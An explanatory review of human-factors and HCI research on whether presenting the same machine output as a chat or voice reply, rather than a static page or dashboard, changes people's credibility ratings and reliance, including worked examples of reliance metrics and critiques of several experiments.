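# How conversational presentation changes people's reliance on the same machine output

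## What is being compared, and how is reliance measured?

Conversational presentation means showing a machine's output as a reply in a dialogue, typed or spoken, usually in full sentences. Plain presentation means showing it as a number, table, chart, highlighted evidence or static text, with no apparent speaker. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) and human-computer interaction compare the two to learn whether presentation alone changes how often people act on an output. Wrong outputs matter most because a presentation that makes people more likely to accept any output also makes them accept more mistakes.

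Suppose a lender's statistical model puts an applicant's risk of default at 70%. One loan officer reads "default risk: 70%" in a table, next to the applicant's income and credit history. Another asks a chatbot, which replies that the applicant will probably struggle to repay, that the risk is about 70%, and that the thin credit history weighs most. Both officers receive the same prediction, but suppose the one using the chatbot turns down more applicants who would have repaid. The dialogue may have caused that, but so may the word "probably" or the reason about credit history, which the officer reading the table had to work out, and most of the difficulty in this field is in telling such causes apart.

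### The parts of a conversation

A chatbot combines several features that a designer could use separately. Turn-taking means that the person asks and the system replies, so information arrives in the order of the person's questions. Text can appear word by word, as if someone were typing it. Prose presents information in sentences rather than in a table. A human-like cue is a name, face, voice, first-person wording or expression of feeling that invites people to treat a system as a person. Warmth is a friendly or caring tone, which a chatbot can have without a name or face. Confident wording leaves out phrases like "probably" and "I am not sure", however accurate the machine is. With voice, people usually hear a sentence only once, whereas they can reread a written one.

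These features may affect reliance in different directions. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* describes an experiment in which people judged how likely they were to dine at a restaurant. Some got the details from a conversation and others from a Yelp-style review page, and in some versions a letter grade was missing. People reacted more negatively to the missing grade in the conversation, and more of them mentioned it when explaining their judgement. A pause in the dialogue made them even more likely to mention it. The experiment measured judgements about restaurants, so it bears only indirectly on machine advice, but it is evidence against assuming that dialogue always makes people less wary.

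### Three grades of sameness

Experiments differ in how much they hold constant between the conversational and plain versions, and this determines what readers can conclude from a difference in the results.

One design keeps the text identical, or nearly so, and changes only its presentation. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, gave 1,222 people in two experiments short passages of general knowledge. The passages appeared as a ChatGPT answer typing itself out, as speech from Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, or as a static Wikipedia entry. Since the content was the same, any difference in ratings has to come from the presentation. That includes the brand, and ChatGPT and Wikipedia have different reputations, so the second experiment added versions without brand names. Zalass-Knyziak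 and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, dealt with a related problem when comparing an article with a ChatGPT conversation. They added a forum post, which looks conversational but has human authors, and matched the texts as closely as they could in length, structure and scope. Holding the text constant makes the task less realistic. Anderl and colleagues' participants watched or listened and never asked a question, so their result cannot include any effect of turn-taking.

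**Same prediction, presented differently.** Some studies keep the advice fixed and change the words and pictures around it. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) presented one loan model's predictions and explanation methods through either a dashboard or a chatbot. This kind of comparison can show that the overall style of presentation changes reliance on identical advice, but not which part of the style is responsible, because several things change at once. Facts that appear side by side in a chart are ranked and emphasised in a sentence, and people who choose their own questions do not all see the same explanations.

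**Same tool or model, different content.** The two versions share a model, a tool or a body of data, but give people different information. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) assigned 134 industrial decision-makers to a dashboard or a large language model chatbot, both of which gave access to manufacturing data. Dashboard users had to find and combine the figures themselves, while the chatbot could combine them for its users, correctly or not. A chatbot retrained to sound warmer also belongs in this grade if its answers change along with its tone. Such results can help a company choose between two products. They are weak evidence about the effect of presentation alone, since people may accept more wrong answers from one system simply because it produces more of them, or more plausible ones.

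### Trust, stated credibility and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Stated credibility is a person's rating of a particular message. For example, Anderl and colleagues asked participants to rate how accurate, trustworthy and believable each passage was on seven-point scales. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the machine's output. Experiments on presentation measure all three, and a rise in one does not establish a rise in another.

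Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. A clerk with a long queue, for example, may follow a system they distrust. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who said they were readier to rely on an AI system followed its recommendations more often, with a correlation of 0.425. What people said therefore accounted for only about 18% of the variation in what they did (0.425 squared), which makes it a weak substitute for observing their decisions.

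Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit's alert system falsely signaled an engine fire. Before the flights, the experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

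Some studies have no behaviour to count. Figliè and colleagues tested a dashboard that issued no separate recommendations for a person to accept or reject, so they measured "intended reliance", a stated willingness to use the system for later decisions. That measure is reasonable for their design, but it means their result is about attitudes rather than behaviour.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

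Over-reliance means accepting machine output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting output that is right. Both terms describe the outcome of a person's decision, not how the person reached it.

Automation bias is one explanation for over-reliance. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, describe it as using automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use the term more loosely, for a tendency to over-rely on an automated system even when other information contradicts it. The narrower sense is worth keeping because someone who weighs all the evidence and still accepts a wrong answer has over-relied without showing automation bias.

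Automation bias produces two kinds of error. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. They make an error of commission when they follow a wrong prompt, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in a flight-simulation experiment published in 1999.

Eighty university students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges moved into a red zone. Half of them also had an automated monitoring aid, a panel that announced events and recommended a response. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, the experimenters told this group that the aid could miss events or give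 faulty information, but that all the other instruments were always accurate. A student who checked the gauges and the map could therefore catch every mistake the aid made.

The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events and a wrong prompt for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events that had no prompt, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%) of the same six. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the six wrong prompts. Only one student resisted all six, and nearly a quarter followed every one. The other group had no prompts to follow, so it has no rate to compare with the 65%.

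By a simple count, students still did better with the aid, responding correctly to 88.67 events on average, against 83.68 without it. On the 88 events where its prompt was right, the aid raised the average from 71.85 correct responses to 83.03, which more than made up for the extra errors. Students who had the aid underestimated its reliability, putting it at roughly 82% when it was 94%, yet they followed its wrong prompts most of the time. Those who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds, though this correlation cannot show which came first.

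Two features of this experiment affect how far it carries over to chatbots. First, the aid was a panel of short alerts with no dialogue or persona, so people can over-rely heavily on output even when it is presented plainly. A chatbot should therefore be compared with a plain display that also misleads people, not with a careful reader working alone. Second, the evidence contradicting the aid was on the same screen and was certain to be correct. A person who reads a false answer to a factual question may have only memory to check it against, so accepting the answer is less obviously a lapse.

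### Counting reliance

Many experiments ask for each decision twice. The person answers alone, sees the machine's output, and then gives a final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that used behavioural measures of appropriate reliance, meaning that people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Twenty of the 22 used a design with two or more steps. It permits these measures:

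- **Agreement rate** = final answers that match the machine's output ÷ all decisions
- **Switch rate** = changes to the machine's answer ÷ decisions where the person first disagreed with it
- **RAIR** (relative positive AI reliance) = switches to the machine's right answer ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the machine right
- **RSR** (relative positive self-reliance) = right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was first right and the machine wrong

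*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making (2024)* gives case-by-case definitions of RAIR and RSR and credits them to Max Schemmer and colleagues, who introduced them in 2023. Both range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Suppose a loan officer judges 100 applications, each with two possible verdicts. For 70 of them, the officer's first verdict matches the model's, and the officer keeps it. The other 30 divide as follows.

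| First verdict | Model | Final verdict | Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Positive AI reliance | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Negative self-reliance | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Positive self-reliance | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Negative AI reliance | 8 |

The officer's initial verdict was wrong in 20 cases where the model was right, and the officer switched in 12 of them, so RAIR is 12/20 = 0.6. The initial verdict was right in 10 cases where the model was wrong, and the officer kept that verdict in 2 of them, so RSR is 2/10 = 0.2. The final verdict matched the model's in 70 + 12 + 8 = 90 cases, an agreement rate of 0.9. The officer switched in 20 of the 30 disagreements, a switch rate of 0.67.

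A colleague who also switches 20 times in those 30 cases, but only where the model is right, has the same agreement rate (0.9) and switch rate (0.67) as the officer, but an RAIR and RSR of 1. The colleague gets all 30 disputed applications right, compared with the officer's 14. If a study reports only that an interface raised agreement from 0.8 to 0.9, readers can't tell whether people using it relied on the model like the officer or like the colleague.

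RAIR and RSR also need to be read together. If someone switched with the same probability whether the model was right or wrong, their RAIR and RSR would on average add up to 1. The officer's add up to 0.8, which is worse than random. The officer switched to the model's answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong and in only 60% of those where it was right. Figliè and colleagues include this pattern among the criteria by which researchers call reliance excessive. Others are an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy, and a higher acceptance rate for wrong suggestions than for right ones. Studies that report "over-reliance" may use any of these criteria, so their percentages are not always comparable.

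Final accuracy does not show how well a person tells right recommendations from wrong ones either. If the officer had switched every time, 20 of the 30 disputed cases would have come out right instead of 14. Schoeffer and colleagues work out how final accuracy depends on how many recommendations a person accepts and which ones. If a machine is right 70% of the time and a person accepts 70% of its recommendations, final accuracy can fall anywhere from 40% to 100%. A person who accepts 70% but cannot tell which are right should expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%, less than the 70% from accepting everything.

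The same divergence appears in data. In *Knowing About Knowing (2023)*, 249 people answered logical reasoning questions with help from an AI system that was right on four of every six questions. People who underestimated their own scores and people who judged them accurately agreed with the system about equally often (0.70 and 0.69), but their RSR was 0.67 and 0.41 respectively. This is weak evidence that modesty helps, since a high score itself makes a person more likely to count as an underestimator. It does show that groups with similar agreement rates can differ widely in RSR. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree (2026)* illustrates a similar problem with composite scores. Adding explanations in ordinary language raised its measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but the effect on acceptance did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice.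 A general rise in acceptance improves such a score whenever the machine is right more often than not.

RAIR and RSR also have limitations. They leave out every case where the person and the machine started with the same wrong answer. Raees and Papangelis note that an older way of scoring counts a person who then sticks with that answer as over-relying. The two-step design also requires a first answer. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions do not begin with one, and that people may cling to a first answer once they have given it. This seems a serious limitation for chatbots, since a person may well ask before forming any view. RSR also often rests on very few cases. In *Knowing About Knowing*, only two questions in each set of six came with wrong advice, so one person's RSR for a set could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and was undefined if the person's first answers to both questions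 were wrong.

### Credulity and discernment

Studies that collect ratings instead of decisions need a different measure. Discernment is how much more credible people find true information than false:

**Discernment** = average credibility rating of true information − average credibility rating of false information

Suppose readers of a static page rate true statements 5.5 out of 7 and false ones 4.5, so that discernment, the difference between the two, is 1. If a chat format moves the ratings to 6 and 5, readers have become more credulous, but discernment is still 1. If it moves them to 5.25 and 4.75, the average stays at 5 while discernment falls to 0.5. A researcher who looked only at the average would report the first change but miss the second, in which readers became worse at telling true statements from false ones.

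RAIR and RSR similarly help distinguish a general rise in acceptance, which raises RAIR and lowers RSR by about the same amount, from a loss of discernment, which lowers their sum.

The distinction between general credulity and discernment also matters for remedies. A warning that lowered every rating by one point would offset general credulity without changing discernment, so people would doubt more true statements as well as more false ones. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero cite a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants in which people already rejected true information more often than they accepted false information.

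## Do people miss more errors when the same text appears as a chat?

The strictest test is to plant mistakes in a passage, show the same words to some people as a chat and to others as a plain page, and compare how well each group tells the mistakes from the accurate statements. Anderl and colleagues ran two such experiments, in June and October 2023, and registered their predictions and analysis plans before each.

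### Planted errors in a page, a chat and a voice reply

The first experiment used six questions that someone might type into a search engine, such as how many people died on the Titanic, what appendicitis is, and what to do if you meet a wolf. The researchers wrote a short accurate answer to each, then made a second version with two to four errors. Some errors were false facts, and others were contradictions that a careful reader could catch without knowing the subject, such as advice to make loud noises at a wolf to avoid being noticed.

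Each participant got three accurate answers and three faulty ones, all from a single source (Wikipedia, ChatGPT or Alexa). The faulty topics were picked at random for each participant, so a topic that people find hard to believe in any version could not distort the comparison. The analysis covered 556 people. The second experiment, with 666 people, kept four of the six topics and gave half the participants the unbranded versions.

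People rated accurate answers as more credible than faulty ones overall, but the size of that gap depended on the presentation. This effect of presentation on the gap had a partial eta squared, the share of variation in ratings that an effect explains after setting aside the other effects in the analysis, of 0.03 in the first experiment and 0.02 in the second. Both effects were small but exceeded the minimum size that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. By comparison, the values for the accuracy of the answers were 0.22 and 0.06.

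The overall figures combine three comparisons, whose results were less consistent. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if presentation had no effect on discernment. Researchers usually call a difference significant when p is below 0.05.

| Comparison of discernment | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Lower for voice than for the static page | p < 0.001 | p = 0.008 |
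| Lower for typed chat than for the static page | p = 0.212 | p = 0.029 |
| Lower for voice than for typed chat | p = 0.02 | p = 0.665 |

Anderl and colleagues conclude that people detect errors better in static text than with either a voice agent or a typed chat agent. Both experiments support this for voice, but only the second supports it for typed chat.

The two results for typed chat are compatible, because a small real effect will often reach significance in one sample and miss it in another. Two details support the second result. The researchers predicted it beforehand, having noticed a hint of it in their first data. They had also dropped a question about the number of bones in the human body, for which people in the chat and voice groups had rated the faulty answer slightly above the accurate one. Keeping that question would have lowered discernment in the conversational formats,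 so dropping it made a difference harder to find. The effect of typed chat is probably real but small, and the evidence for it in this pair of experiments is one confirmed prediction.

The pattern did not differ detectably between a chat presented as ChatGPT and one presented as a generic chatbot (p = 0.855). This is evidence against the idea that people were simply responding to ChatGPT's reputation, but it is not conclusive. With 666 people split across six versions, each group had about 111, so a modest effect of branding could have gone unnoticed.

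The researchers also excluded people who admitted looking up the facts during the experiment, about 7% of each sample, with no detectable difference between formats. The results therefore apply to people who judged an answer without checking it. Participants also only watched or listened. Anderl and colleagues argue that real use would strengthen the effect, because a system feels more like a person when someone talks to it directly. That is plausible, but someone who can ask questions can also ask a follow-up that exposes a contradiction, and the experiments cannot show which influence is greater.

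Participants also rated how much they trusted information from each kind of source in general. They rated online encyclopedias highest, and voice assistants and chatbots about equally. But they found individual passages more credible from the voice assistant than from the encyclopedia. Asking them only which sources they trust would therefore have given a misleading idea of how they judge actual answers.

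### What the mediation analysis can and cannot explain

After the last passage, Anderl and colleagues asked participants how easy the information had been to take in (processing fluency), how much they had felt they were dealing with an intelligent being (social presence), how much they had enjoyed it, and how much mental effort they had put in. They then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between presentation and credibility these experiences accounted for.

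Social presence was higher with the agents than with the static page. In the first experiment, it averaged 3.72 out of 7 for the typed chat, 3.41 for the voice and 2.49 for the page, and people who felt more of it gave higher credibility ratings. But listeners found the information harder to take in (fluency averaged 5.61, against 5.95 for the chat and 5.97 for the page), and people who found it harder gave lower credibility ratings. Enjoyment was less consistent. People enjoyed the static page more than the voice in the first experiment, and the typed chat more than the other two formats in the second. Mental effort did not differ between formats, although the researchers had expected listeners to process the information less thoroughly.

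The difference between the agents and the static page remained about as large after accounting for these experiences. The researchers suggest that the positive and negative routes cancelled each other out. The main cause may instead have been something they did not measure.

The experiment does not establish any of these experiences as a cause, for two reasons. It randomised the presentation, but not how fluent or social the presentation felt. Participants also reported their experiences after rating every passage, so someone who had already decided that the answers were credible may have remembered them as clearer, or the speaker as more intelligent.

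The analysis also predicted average credibility, not the gap between accurate and faulty answers. Even if social presence raises credibility, it could do so equally for both, which would not explain why people miss errors. Anderl and colleagues propose experiments that would change the experiences directly, for instance by using a less readable font or a more mechanical voice, or by reminding readers of the static page that humans wrote it.

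### False health claims as an article, a chat and a forum post

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero found a larger difference for text on a screen. They showed 405 people four short health texts in Polish, as screenshots of an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. A fact-checking service had judged two of the claims true (that soaking the feet in warm water helps to reduce a fever, and that vitamin C does not prevent infections) and two false (that urine therapy works, and that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication). Participants rated the credibility of each text from 1 to 5.

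| Format | True claims | False claims | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

Discernment was 46% lower in the ChatGPT format and 63% lower in the forum format than in the article. (The article's discernment score is 0.99 when calculated from unrounded averages, rather than 1.00.) Ratings of true claims did not differ detectably between formats (p = 0.514), so the whole drop came from people finding false claims more believable in the two conversational formats. Partial eta squared for this pattern was 0.07, more than twice the figure in either of Anderl and colleagues' experiments.

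Most of this doesn't show up in the averages over all four texts, which were 2.67 for the article and 2.82 for the ChatGPT conversation. The difference was not significant, and the researchers' prediction that the chat would be more credible overall failed. The false claims also averaged below 3, the midpoint of the scale, in every format, so people who saw them as a chat still leaned towards disbelief, though less firmly.

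The forum post, which had human authors, was meant to help show how much of this effect is due to conversation. If the ChatGPT and forum formats had similar effects, the conversational form would be a better explanation than belief in machines. But the forum post also carried a username suggesting health expertise, so readers may have believed it because they took the writer for a doctor. It also had voting buttons and a thread layout, and any of these features could explain why readers rated its false claims highly.

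The comparison between the article and the ChatGPT conversation is cleaner, but the article had a photograph and sharing buttons, while the conversation had no images. True claims were no less credible in the article, which suggests that people didn't distrust it simply because it looked like a dubious health article. A mismatch between a particular text and its layout is harder to rule out. For example, urine therapy might look especially absurd as a news article, while advice about vitamin C looks ordinary anywhere. With only two false texts, one such mismatch could produce much of the difference.

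The sample raises another doubt. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero started with 574 survey entries and removed people who had not finished, had failed an attention check or, in 49 cases, had misidentified the format they had just seen. This left 141 people in the article group, 146 in the ChatGPT group and 118 in the forum group. If careless participants were more likely to drop out of one group than another, the groups were no longer strictly comparable. This is more of a concern for the forum group, which was the smallest. Four-fifths of the participants were women, and most of the original entries came from students earning course credit.

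Despite these problems, the result adds to the 2023 experiments because participants saw only static screenshots, with no typing, sound or interaction. If the difference between the article and the ChatGPT conversation holds up with more texts, a picture of a dialogue is enough to make false claims more believable.

### Reading against listening

In Anderl and colleagues' experiments, the voice assistant lowered discernment more consistently than the typed chat did. Unlike a static page, a voice assistant's answer is both conversational and spoken, and listening may make errors harder to notice with or without dialogue.

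Gaiser and Utz, in *Is Hearing Really Believing?* (2024), compared search results shown as text with the same words spoken by a smart speaker. Both came from an invented service, Yoursearch, so neither had an existing reputation. The two experiments, with 399 and 398 people in Germany, each used six answers, three of which contained false information, such as advice to feed a wolf.

In the first experiment, accurate answers scored 5.79 out of 7 whether people read or heard them. False answers scored 5.16 in writing and 5.48 in speech, so discernment, the gap between accurate and false answers, fell from 0.63 to 0.31. In the second experiment it fell from 0.60 to 0.38. The accurate and false answers concerned different questions, so the topics may account for some of each gap. But readers and listeners got the same topics, so this cannot explain why the gap was smaller for listeners.

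Gaiser and Utz also varied whether each answer credited a reputable source, a less reputable source, or no source. In both experiments, listeners rated unsourced answers about as credible as answers that credited a reputable source (5.79 against 5.80, then 5.91 against 5.81). Readers rated unsourced answers lower in the first experiment (5.37 against 5.65) but about the same in the second (5.58 against 5.60). These results show fairly clearly that listeners did not penalise a missing source, but it is much less clear that readers do.

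These experiments are not independent of Anderl and colleagues' work. Sonja Utz co-wrote both papers, both come from the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM) in Tübingen, and both used questions about wolves and bones. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), IWM's announcement of Franziska Gaiser's doctoral thesis, reports the same conclusion about spoken information from the same line of research.

An experiment without a machine adviser offers independent support. In *Listening Speaks to Our Intuition While Reading Promotes Analytic Thought* (2022), Geipel and Keysar gave 89 Americans 30 trivia questions, half in writing and half as recordings of human speakers. A third of the questions contained a false premise. One asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though the biblical character was Noah. Participants were warned that some questions might be faulty and could press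 a button marked "Wrong".

People caught 53% of the false premises when reading and 43% when listening. Each format had five faulty questions, so the difference is about half a question per person. They gave the tempting wrong answer ("two", in the case of Moses) 37% of the time when reading and 49% when listening. They answered 81% of ordinary questions correctly when reading and 80% when listening. This experiment complements the credibility ratings because it counted the errors people caught.

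Geipel and Keysar doubt that listeners miss more errors mainly because they can't go back over a sentence as readers can. If listeners had lost track of the words, they should have done worse on the ordinary questions as well. The order of the formats also mattered. People who listened first and then read caught fewer errors when listening, while those who read first caught about as many in either format. The researchers suggest that reading put people in a more analytic frame of mind, which lasted when they went on to listen.

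A later experiment in the same paper tested the explanation directly. Some participants read short riddles one phrase at a time on successive screens, with no way to go back. A typical riddle asks what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second place. The correct answer is second, but many people answer first. The researchers report that listening led to more intuitive answers than reading in all five of their experiments, which had 1,243 participants in total. One of the five was in Chinese.

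*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) instead showed everyone the same text and added a voice for half of them. The 2,165 American adults in the study clicked to ask a simulated chatbot 20 prepared questions about health, careers, medications, travel and cooking, and its replies appeared in speech bubbles. Those who also heard a synthetic voice speak the replies rated the information as more accurate. The effect was weaker than average for answers about medications and careers.

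Although the voice could make replies seem more accurate, it had no overall effect on how trustworthy people found the system, how risky they thought a mistake would be, or whether they said they would check the answer elsewhere. The experiment did not compare correct with incorrect replies, so it can show that adding a voice to text makes people more credulous, but not that it makes them worse at noticing errors.

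### A null result with accurate texts

Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, found no effect of format on how people rated the texts. They showed 606 English speakers four texts, on the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate, as images of a ChatGPT window, a Wikipedia page or plain text. People rated each text on 11 qualities, which the researchers grouped into competence, trustworthiness, clarity and engagement.

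The formats did not differ significantly on any of the four measures. Median trustworthiness was 4.25 out of 5 in all three formats, and median competence ranged from 4.25 to 4.33. People spent about the same time reading each format and made about the same number of mistakes on comprehension questions. The sample was larger than the researchers had calculated they would need to detect a small effect, so a shortage of participants is not an obvious explanation for the lack of significant differences.

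Anderl and colleagues cite this result and suggest that the format had no effect because still images made ChatGPT's conversational nature less noticeable than a recording of it typing would have. That may be part of the reason, but three years later Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero also used still images and found a clear difference between an article and a ChatGPT conversation.

The absence of errors in the texts better explains Huschens and colleagues' null result. They took half the texts from Wikipedia and had ChatGPT write the other half, then checked ChatGPT's versions and found no major mistakes. Their participants therefore judged only accurate statements on uncontroversial subjects. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero also found no difference between formats for true claims, and in Gaiser and Utz's first experiment, accurate answers scored the same in writing and in speech. On this reading,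 the null result is consistent with the other findings, because format matters mainly when there are errors to notice.

High ratings may partly explain why Huschens and colleagues found that the interface had no effect on credibility. When most people already rate a text above 4 out of 5, a format has little room to raise its credibility. The experiment also used only accurate texts, so it can't support their broader conclusion that the interface has no influence at all on how credible people find a text.

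The wording did affect people's ratings. Whatever the interface, they rated the texts written by ChatGPT as clearer and somewhat more engaging than those from Wikipedia, but no more competent or trustworthy. An experimenter who compared real ChatGPT answers with real Wikipedia entries might therefore mistake an effect of the prose for an effect of the chat window.

### Health answers by text, speech and robot

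*Trust by Interface* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports what looks like the opposite ranking, with people trusting text more than speech. The researchers connected GPT-4 to a chat page, an Amazon Echo Dot smart speaker and a home-made robot with a speaker inside. Sixteen people used all three, in varying orders, to look up answers to health questions such as what causes memory loss. Unlike participants in the screenshot and screencast experiments, they could ask follow-up questions. After each task they rated their trust in the information.

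Trust was highest for the text chat, but the difference was significant only between text and robot (p = 0.024), not between text and speech (p = 0.628) or speech and robot (p = 0.122). A common correction for making three comparisons would lower the threshold for significance from 0.05 to about 0.017, and the difference between text and robot would no longer be significant. The researchers therefore overstate their results when they say that people trusted the text interface more than the others.

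The experiment also did not compare chat with a plain page, since all three interfaces were conversational. All three used GPT-4, but it composed its answers live, so the wording was not identical across interfaces. Each participant tried all three, so the ratings probably reflect a deliberate comparison of a familiar chat page with an unfamiliar robot. In interviews, participants gave familiarity as a leading reason for their trust, and those who found an interface easier to use also trusted it more.

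Anderl and colleagues saw a similar contrast, in which people preferred the encyclopedia as a source but found individual passages more credible when they came from a voice assistant. Asking people to compare interfaces may bring out their general opinion of each, while someone who hears a single answer has no reason to think about the interface.

Several of Sun and colleagues' participants also said that text let them go back, compare pieces of information and work out what to ask next. If reading helps people catch errors, as the experiments on listening suggest, that is a good reason to trust a text interface more. We don't know whether reading helped these 16 people catch errors, because the researchers didn't plant any.

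## Does a chat interface cause more over-reliance than a dashboard?

Decisions test reliance better than credibility ratings do, because people have to act on the machine's output or refuse it, whereas they lose nothing by rating a false passage as credible. Gaole He and colleagues asked people to judge loan applications with help from a model that made the same predictions whichever interface explained them.

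### Ten loan applications and five interfaces

Each participant worked through ten applications. For each one, they read eleven facts about the applicant, such as income, loan amount and credit history, and decided whether the applicant was creditworthy. They then saw the model's prediction and could change their decision. Each correct decision earned a bonus of five pence.

The researchers picked the applications so that the model was right about seven and wrong about three. Its errors were rejecting two creditworthy applicants and approving one who was not creditworthy. In a pilot, 20 people working without the model got about 60% right, so the model was more accurate than most participants.

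One group saw the prediction with no explanation. The other four groups could consult five kinds of explanation, including a chart that ranked the facts by their influence on the prediction and a description of the smallest change to the application that would reverse the prediction. The dashboard put each kind under its own tab. A scripted chat gave the same explanations as replies to questions that people picked from buttons and menus. An "evaluative" chat used a similar script but steered people towards the three facts they had named as most important to their first decision, so that they could compare their reasons with the explanations of the prediction. The last group could type any question, and GPT-4, a large language model (LLM) made by OpenAI, chose an explanation method and wrote the reply.

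The dashboard and the scripted chat match fairly closely, but the chat made people view at least two explanations per application before moving on.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Evaluative chat | LLM chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61 | 61 | 62 | 61 | 61 |
| Agreement rate | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
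| Final accuracy | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Right recommendations accepted | 76% | 86% | 90% | 85% | 87% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 70% | 85% | 87% | 85% | 93% |

He and colleagues do not report the last two rows, but anyone can work them out from the agreement rate and final accuracy. With only two possible verdicts, a final decision is correct if the person accepts a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one. If people accept a share *a* of the right recommendations and a share *b* of the wrong ones, then:

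- agreement = 0.7*a* + 0.3*b*
- accuracy = 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *b*)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *b* = (agreement − accuracy + 0.3) ÷ 0.6. For the LLM chat, *b* = (0.89 − 0.63 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6 = 0.93. These shares cover every wrong recommendation, while RSR covers only those where the person's first verdict was right.

### Explanations did more than conversation

All four explanation interfaces lowered RSR significantly compared with the bare prediction. People who used the dashboard, which involved no dialogue, accepted 85% of the wrong recommendations, against 70% for people who saw no explanation. They also accepted more of the right ones, 86% against 76%, so their final accuracy was similar. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups, and every group scored below the 70% they would have got by accepting every recommendation.

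The scripted chat did not differ reliably from the dashboard, but this doesn't show that the two are equivalent. Its RSR was slightly lower (0.23 against 0.29) and its RAIR slightly higher (0.60 against 0.50). A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives a 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.21 lower RSR in the scripted chat to 0.09 higher, so the chat could be moderately worse than the dashboard or no worse at all.

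The evaluative chat, which compared people's own reasons with the model's, did not help either. Although He and colleagues had predicted that it would improve reliance, they found no significant difference between it and the ordinary scripted chat.

When the model wrongly contradicted a correct first verdict, people in the LLM chat group kept their verdict only 11% of the time on average, significantly less than the dashboard group's 29%. The two groups switched about equally often when the model was right (RAIR of 0.48 and 0.50), so this looks more like a reduced ability to tell right advice from wrong than a general rise in acceptance.

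The difference looks smaller as a count of mistakes. The LLM group accepted 93% of wrong recommendations and the dashboard group accepted 85%. With three wrong recommendations per person, that is about one extra mistake for every four people. The increase from no explanation to the dashboard was nearly twice as large.

### How firm is the LLM result?

He and colleagues added the LLM chat group as a follow-up, recruiting 61 people after preregistering their hypotheses for the other four groups. Because they recruited this group separately, random assignment could not make it comparable to the others, and its members may have differed in ways unrelated to the interface.

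The result also rests on few decisions. Each person saw three wrong recommendations, and if their first verdicts were right about 60% of the time, as in the pilot, fewer than two of the three counted towards RSR on average, or roughly 110 decisions in each group. By the same rough calculation as before, the true difference in RSR between the dashboard and the LLM chat could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.31. The LLM chat's RSR was also not significantly lower than that of either scripted chat, so the experiment is not firm evidence that the language model, rather than the chat format, lowered RSR.

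Even if the difference is real, its cause is unclear, because the LLM group did not see the same explanations. GPT-4 wrote a new reply each time and elaborated on the output of the explanation methods. The LLM group also opened the chart of how a single fact affects predictions less often, 3.6 times on average compared with about 14 in the scripted chats, and used three of the other methods more.

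Rushing is unlikely to explain the over-reliance. The LLM group took 62 minutes on average, compared with 52 for the scripted chat, 34 for the dashboard and 22 for the bare prediction. They probably spent some of that time waiting, since each application needed about 13 calls to GPT-4, and the long session may have tired them. But spending more time with explanations did not make them more critical.

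This evidence is a reason to suspect that an LLM chat increases over-reliance compared with a dashboard, but it is too weak to settle the matter. The comparison is worth repeating with random assignment and many more wrong recommendations.

### What the abstract claims about understanding and trust

In their abstract, He and colleagues state that the conversational interface led to a better understanding of the system and higher trust than the dashboard did, but their hypothesis tests support neither claim.

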